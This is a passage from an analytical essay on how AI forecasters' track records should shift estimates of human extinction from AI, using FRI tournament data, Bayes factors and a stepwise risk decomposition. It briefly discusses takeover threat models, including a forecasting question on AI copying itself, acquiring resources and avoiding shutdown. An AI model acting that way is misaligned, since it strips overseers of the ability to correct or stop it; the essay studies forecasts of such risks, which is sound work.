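The strength of the contrast depends on which predictions count as technical. If the nine outcomes were independent and the subject made no difference, the five successes would all fall in the first five rows only once in 126 times. But Nardo calls those five only "mostly technical". The second is about revenue, and the fifth is partly about how companies behave. If we count these two as non-technical, three out of three technical predictions succeeded, compared with two out of six others. The technical predictions would have a perfect record by chance about one time in eight.

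The outcomes weren't independent. Kokotajlo got the technical predictions right largely by expecting language models to keep improving as companies made them bigger. All four failures came from expecting AI to have a much greater effect on what people read and believe than it did. The predictions may therefore amount to only one success and one failure, in which case the technical one would be the success half the time by luck alone.

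A second example comes from *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo wrote with several others. Nardo judges its technical forecasts roughly on track. But it predicted that China would centralise its AI companies and computing power by the middle of 2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. This political forecast was too bold, which is a different kind of mistake from the overly cautious revenue forecasts that some of the same people had made.

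Other forecasters' records support Nardo more strongly than these two scenarios do. The AI Digest's readers were close on most benchmarks but not on revenue or public concern. The LEAP panel did badly on mathematics and coding but has done well so far on the easier questions about GDP and jobs. Evidently, forecasters who are accurate about AI's abilities aren't always accurate about its effects, and vice versa.

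These examples show that the same people can do well on one subject and badly on another, but not who would have done better on the second subject. Kokotajlo's political predictions may have failed because politics is hard for everyone to predict, and someone with a good record on AI might still predict AI politics better than the average person. Testing this would require giving the same political questions to people with good and bad records on AI, which Nardo doesn't do.

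Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 scenario over a weekend, as a single detailed story covering five years. *AI 2027* took a team several months and looked only about two years ahead, yet it gave wide ranges of possible dates. Nardo takes this change as a warning sign that politics has made the future harder to predict. It could also mean that the forecasters have become better at admitting uncertainty, which would be a reason to trust them more.

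A good record of forecasting AI benchmarks is a better reason to trust someone's forecasts of how capable AI will become than their forecasts of how society will respond. Superforecasters have their best records on politics, which could make them more useful for predicting society's response, at least in the short run. A reader who divides the extinction estimate into steps can give each group more weight on the steps where its record is relevant.

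## How far the record should move an extinction estimate

A reader who trusted both groups equally in 2022 could average their forecasts for human extinction from AI by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%, so the average is 1.69%. The four AI tests favour the experts' forecasts by a Bayes factor of roughly 3 to 8 after an allowance for their common surprise, and 65 without one. If a factor of 3 applied to extinction too, equal odds would become 3 to 1, and the experts would get 75% of the weight:

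0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 0.38% = 2.35%

This linear average suits someone who thinks one of the two figures is right but doesn't know which. A geometric average multiplies instead of adding, so a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% counts the same as one from 1% to 2%. With weight w on the experts, the geometric average is 3^w × 0.38^(1 − w) per cent.

| Bayes factor for the experts | Experts' weight | Linear average | Geometric average |
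|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 3 | 75% | 2.35% | 1.79% |
| 8 | 89% | 2.71% | 2.38% |
| 65 | 98.5% | 2.96% | 2.91% |

Switching from the linear to the geometric average lowers the starting estimate by 0.62 points. A Bayes factor of 3 raises the linear average by 0.66 points, so the choice of average changes the estimate about as much as the record does.

### How much of the record carries over

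The table assumes that a group three times as credible about benchmarks is also three times as credible about extinction. Little evidence supports this, since the one study that scored forecasts over 25 years found that specialists had a lasting advantage in one of two subjects but not in the other. One way to allow for doubt about whether credibility carries over is to raise the Bayes factor to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 makes the factor 1, so the record has no effect, while a power of 1 counts the record in full.

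Raising a factor of 3 to the power of 0.3 reduces it to about 1.4. The experts then get 58% of the weight, and the linear average is 1.9%.

| Power | Linear, factor of 3 | Linear, factor of 8 | Geometric, factor of 3 | Geometric, factor of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76% | 1.83% | 1.13% | 1.19% |
| 0.3 | 1.90% | 2.09% | 1.26% | 1.46% |
| 0.5 | 2.04% | 2.32% | 1.41% | 1.75% |
| 1 | 2.35% | 2.71% | 1.79% | 2.38% |

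The power is a judgement. Nobody has measured it, and nobody could without many more long-range forecasts whose outcomes are known.

A second method gives a similar answer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the benchmark results bear fully on extinction, and a 70% chance that they have no bearing on it. If they do bear on it, they are three times as probable when the experts are right about extinction as when the superforecasters are, say 3 units against 1. If they don't, they are equally probable either way, say 2 units each. The Bayes factor is then

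(0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 2) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2) = 2.3 / 1.7 ≈ 1.35

The two methods differ when the record is strong. Raising a factor of 65 to the power of 0.3 shrinks it to 3.5. The second method shrinks it to 1.8, and can't give more than 1.86 however lopsided the benchmark results are. So a reader who seriously doubts that the results are relevant has little reason to care whether the right factor is 3 or 65.

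### Estimates outside the range

As with the forecasts for AI spending, any weighted average of the two groups' estimates must fall between them, here between 0.38% and 3%, but the right answer may well lie outside that range.

Other well-informed people have given much higher estimates. In April and May 2023, FRI ran an "adversarial collaboration", a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that after eight weeks, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

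FRI picked these people because they disagreed, so 20% is not a typical expert's view. But a reader who gives it a weight of just 10%, and divides the rest equally between 0.38% and 3%, arrives at 3.5%. This changes the estimate more than even the uncorrected factor of 65 does. Deciding whose opinions to include can therefore matter more than adjusting the weights afterwards.

Reweighting also leaves each group's forecast where it stood in October 2022, before anyone knew how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters may have learned since then that AI is more dangerous than it seemed, even if they learned nothing about their own reliability. In the simple two-speed model, the superforecasters gave fast progress a 10% chance and the experts gave it 29%. If all the extinction risk lay in futures with fast progress, learning that progress was fast should raise the superforecasters' estimate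 from 0.38% to 3.8% and the experts' from 3% to about 10%. Those are upper limits, and neither estimate should change if the speed of progress made no difference to the risk.

### Three steps to extinction

To see how much of the risk depends on speed, we can divide it into three steps:

P(extinction) = P(advanced AI by 2100) × P(loss of control or misuse, given advanced AI) × P(extinction, given loss of control or misuse)

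Benchmark results bear mainly on the first step, and the superforecasters' estimate for that step was already high. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, so they gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and raising that chance to 100% would at most double their extinction estimate. They gave it a 95% chance by 2120, and a straight line between the two dates implies about 80% by 2100. Raising that to 100% would increase the extinction estimate by only a quarter, from 0.38% to 0.48%. The AI experts' median date was 2046, and they already gave advanced AI a 95% chance of arriving by 2100.

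The question of whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists gives a similar result. The superforecasters put the chance of this by 2100 at 74.8%, and the AI experts put it at 87%. The experts' extinction estimate was 7.9 times the superforecasters', but the difference between their AGI forecasts accounts for a factor of only 1.16. The remaining factor of 6.8 must come from the later steps.

Forecasters who disagree sharply about the near future may agree about 2100. In January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 81% by 2100, according to Hadshar. The superforecasters put the chance that Bostrom would say AGI exists at 1% by 2030 and 75% by 2100. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 30 percentage points for 2030 to 6 for 2100, although their definitions differ and Samotsvety, unlike the superforecasters, had seen ChatGPT.

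There is much more room under the stricter definition in the survey after the tournament, which gave superforecasters' medians of 13% for AGI by 2070, 0.225% for extinction overall, and 1% for extinction if AGI did arrive by then. AI experts gave AGI by 2070 a 20% chance. Treating these medians as one person's beliefs, early arrival contributes 0.13 × 1% = 0.13 points of the 0.225%, which leaves a risk of about 0.11% if it doesn't happen. If AI's recent progress raised the chance of early arrival from 13% to 50%, the total would be

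0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.11% ≈ 0.55%

A reader who keeps the superforecasters' other beliefs and changes only the arrival dates more than doubles the group's extinction estimate. Even certainty of arrival by 2070 would raise it to only 1%, a third of the experts' 3%.

The adversarial collaboration shows even more clearly where participants disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. Dividing the medians gives a rough probability for each step.

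| Step | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% | 0.98 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity, given powerful AI | 36% | 1.1% | 33 |
| Existential catastrophe, given those deaths | 63% | 12% | 5 |
| All three | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |

The two sides agreed on the step we can learn most about from benchmarks. Nearly all their disagreement was about what powerful AI would do and how hard it would be to kill the people who survived the first disaster.

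One reply is that the steps aren't independent. If AI arrives sooner, governments and researchers have less time to prepare, which could make both later steps more likely. Suppose the three probabilities are 80%, 5% and 10%, for a combined probability of 0.4%. Raising only the first to 95% gives 0.48%. If the shorter preparation time also raises the others to 10% and 15%, the combined probability is 1.4%. Early arrival also leaves more years before 2100 for something to go wrong. If AI arrives in 2040 instead of 2060, and the yearly risk after it arrives is constant and small, the risk by 2100 is about one and a half times as high.

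Faster progress could also make people safer by alarming them. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates during the study, and three of them cited the reaction of governments and the public. OpenAI had just released GPT-4. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because they had come to think a slowdown in AI research was more likely.

The participants also forecast the risk on the assumption that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought a lower one, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign that AI was powerful, and others as a sign that people could control it. Fast progress therefore may not raise the probabilities of the later steps, although it seems more likely to raise them than to lower them.

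### What would change the disputants' minds

The participants and FRI's staff proposed about 250 events that might change people's estimates. FRI turned the most promising ones into forecasting questions, mostly due by 2030. Participants gave the probability of each event and the risk of existential catastrophe if it happened, and FRI calculated the risk if it didn't. The table shows medians for some of these questions.

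| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
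| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1.0% / 0.02% |

Neither side expected progress in mathematics to matter much. The first question covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems on the Hilbert and Millennium Prize lists. The answer is yes if a panel of experts agrees that someone used an AI system to find the key pieces of a solution. If the Navier–Stokes solution that Todd reports holds up, it could count.

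Based on the participants' earlier answers, a yes should barely change the sceptics' estimates of extinction risk and should slightly lower the concerned group's. The sceptics also thought a yes twice as likely as the concerned group did, so a yes would favour their forecasts by 2 to 1. That ratio should be given little weight, because participants spent only about ten minutes on each such question. But the forecasts do count against the idea that people who worry more about AI always expect more of it.

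The question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown would do the most to narrow the disagreement between the two sides. Even so, the answer would reduce a typical pair's 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about one point on average. Most of that reduction would come from the concerned participants lowering their estimates if evaluators found nothing. The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold after a positive finding, but they gave that outcome only a 1% chance.

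Anyone with a very low estimate must expect it to change little. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, a person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise their estimate above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptics' small expected changes are therefore partly due to arithmetic, and don't prove that they would ignore strong evidence.

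The sceptics would change their minds if superforecasters did, and the concerned group would if AI safety researchers did. Participants may have assumed that people whose reasoning they trusted would change their minds only for a good reason. If so, the two sides disagree partly about which experts to trust, and a few benchmark scores are unlikely to settle that.

People may also misjudge how they will react to future events. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet some of them lowered those estimates within weeks when policymakers began to pay attention.

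### Waiting for the extinction forecasts to resolve

Human survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' figure over the experts' by a factor of only 1.03. A reader who favours the experts by 3 to 1 because of the benchmarks would still favour them by 2.9 to 1, and it would take about 41 independent results of this kind to cancel the factor of 3. Extinction would favour the experts' figure by a factor of 7.9, but nobody would be left to use that evidence.

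Forecasts of smaller disasters are a slightly better test, because people would survive to learn from the outcome. The tournament also covered catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing one by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. If AI causes one by then, the Bayes factor will be 5.6 in favour of the experts. If it doesn't, the Bayes factor will be 1.11 in favour of the superforecasters.

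Until a rare disaster happens, forecasters who ignore the risk have better records than those who estimate it correctly. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere gives the example of a world with a 2% chance, presumably each year, of a pandemic or other large catastrophe. On average it takes 50 years for one to occur, and until then people who say nearly 0% outscore those who correctly say 2%.

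If the true annual risk of a catastrophe is 2%, a forecaster who says 0% can still stay slightly ahead of one who says 2% for a long time. The 0% forecast does better by 0.0004 on the Brier score in each year without a catastrophe, and there is an even chance of going 34 years without one. When a catastrophe does happen, the forecaster who said 2% gains about 0.04 on the other, which makes up for 99 quiet years. The better forecaster can therefore expect to win eventually on pandemics, but not on extinction, because extinction would also end the scoring.

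Uneventful years are therefore a poor reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38%, but anyone with a higher estimate could use the same argument to avoid being proved wrong. Survival would favour 0.38% over an estimate of 20% by only 1.25 to 1.

### How large a change the record justifies

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, and it concludes that accuracy so far provides "limited evidence" about whose estimates are most credible. When it published the adversarial collaboration, it also left open how much to trust a side about 2100 if that side turns out to be right about AI in 2030. This caution fits a low power in the transfer calculation, such as 0.1 or 0.3. However, the lack of correlation is a weak reason to ignore the record, because the test could detect so little.

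A much larger change would make sense if one habit of thought caused both the low benchmark forecasts and the low extinction forecasts. Sempere suggests that people who practise on short-run questions may learn that things change more slowly than expected, which is a good rule over a year but perhaps not over decades. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed the same assumption among the sceptics, who tended to reason that rapid extinction is unlikely because the world usually changes slowly. If that assumption explains most of the 0.38%, the benchmark results test it fairly directly, and the power should be close to 1.

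The sceptics' longer-range answers give this argument some support. The sceptics were asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human wellbeing.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

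Medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole, but the sceptics clearly thought AI was nearly as dangerous in the long run as the concerned group did, and expected most of the danger to come later. Their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing humans, and robots to develop more slowly than software. If AI is developing much faster than they assumed, some of the risk they placed in the next century belongs in this one.

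However, many of the sceptics' reasons had nothing to do with the speed of AI progress. They argued that killing everyone is very hard, that an AI might have no wish to do so, and that people would respond to early signs of danger. A high score on a mathematics test doesn't contradict these arguments. The disagreement about progress could also be small. The superforecasters' median year for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Both were too late, and a five-year difference seems a poor explanation for an eightfold difference in their estimates of extinction risk.

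The experts may also be inclined to expect disaster in general. In the forecasts that Rodriguez and Harris discuss in their interview with Ezra Karger, domain experts put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. The experts also gave higher probabilities for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, though the gap was widest for AI. Good forecasts of AI benchmarks are not evidence that this broader pessimism is correct.

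How far someone should move therefore depends on why their estimate was low. If they thought the risk was 0.38% mainly because advanced AI seemed far away, the record is a good reason to at least double that figure, and perhaps to go well beyond 1% if they also think a faster pace leaves too little time to prepare. If they accepted that such AI would probably arrive this century but thought it very unlikely to kill everyone, they have much less reason to move. To justify moving to 3%, they would need evidence about how AI systems behave and how well people can control them.
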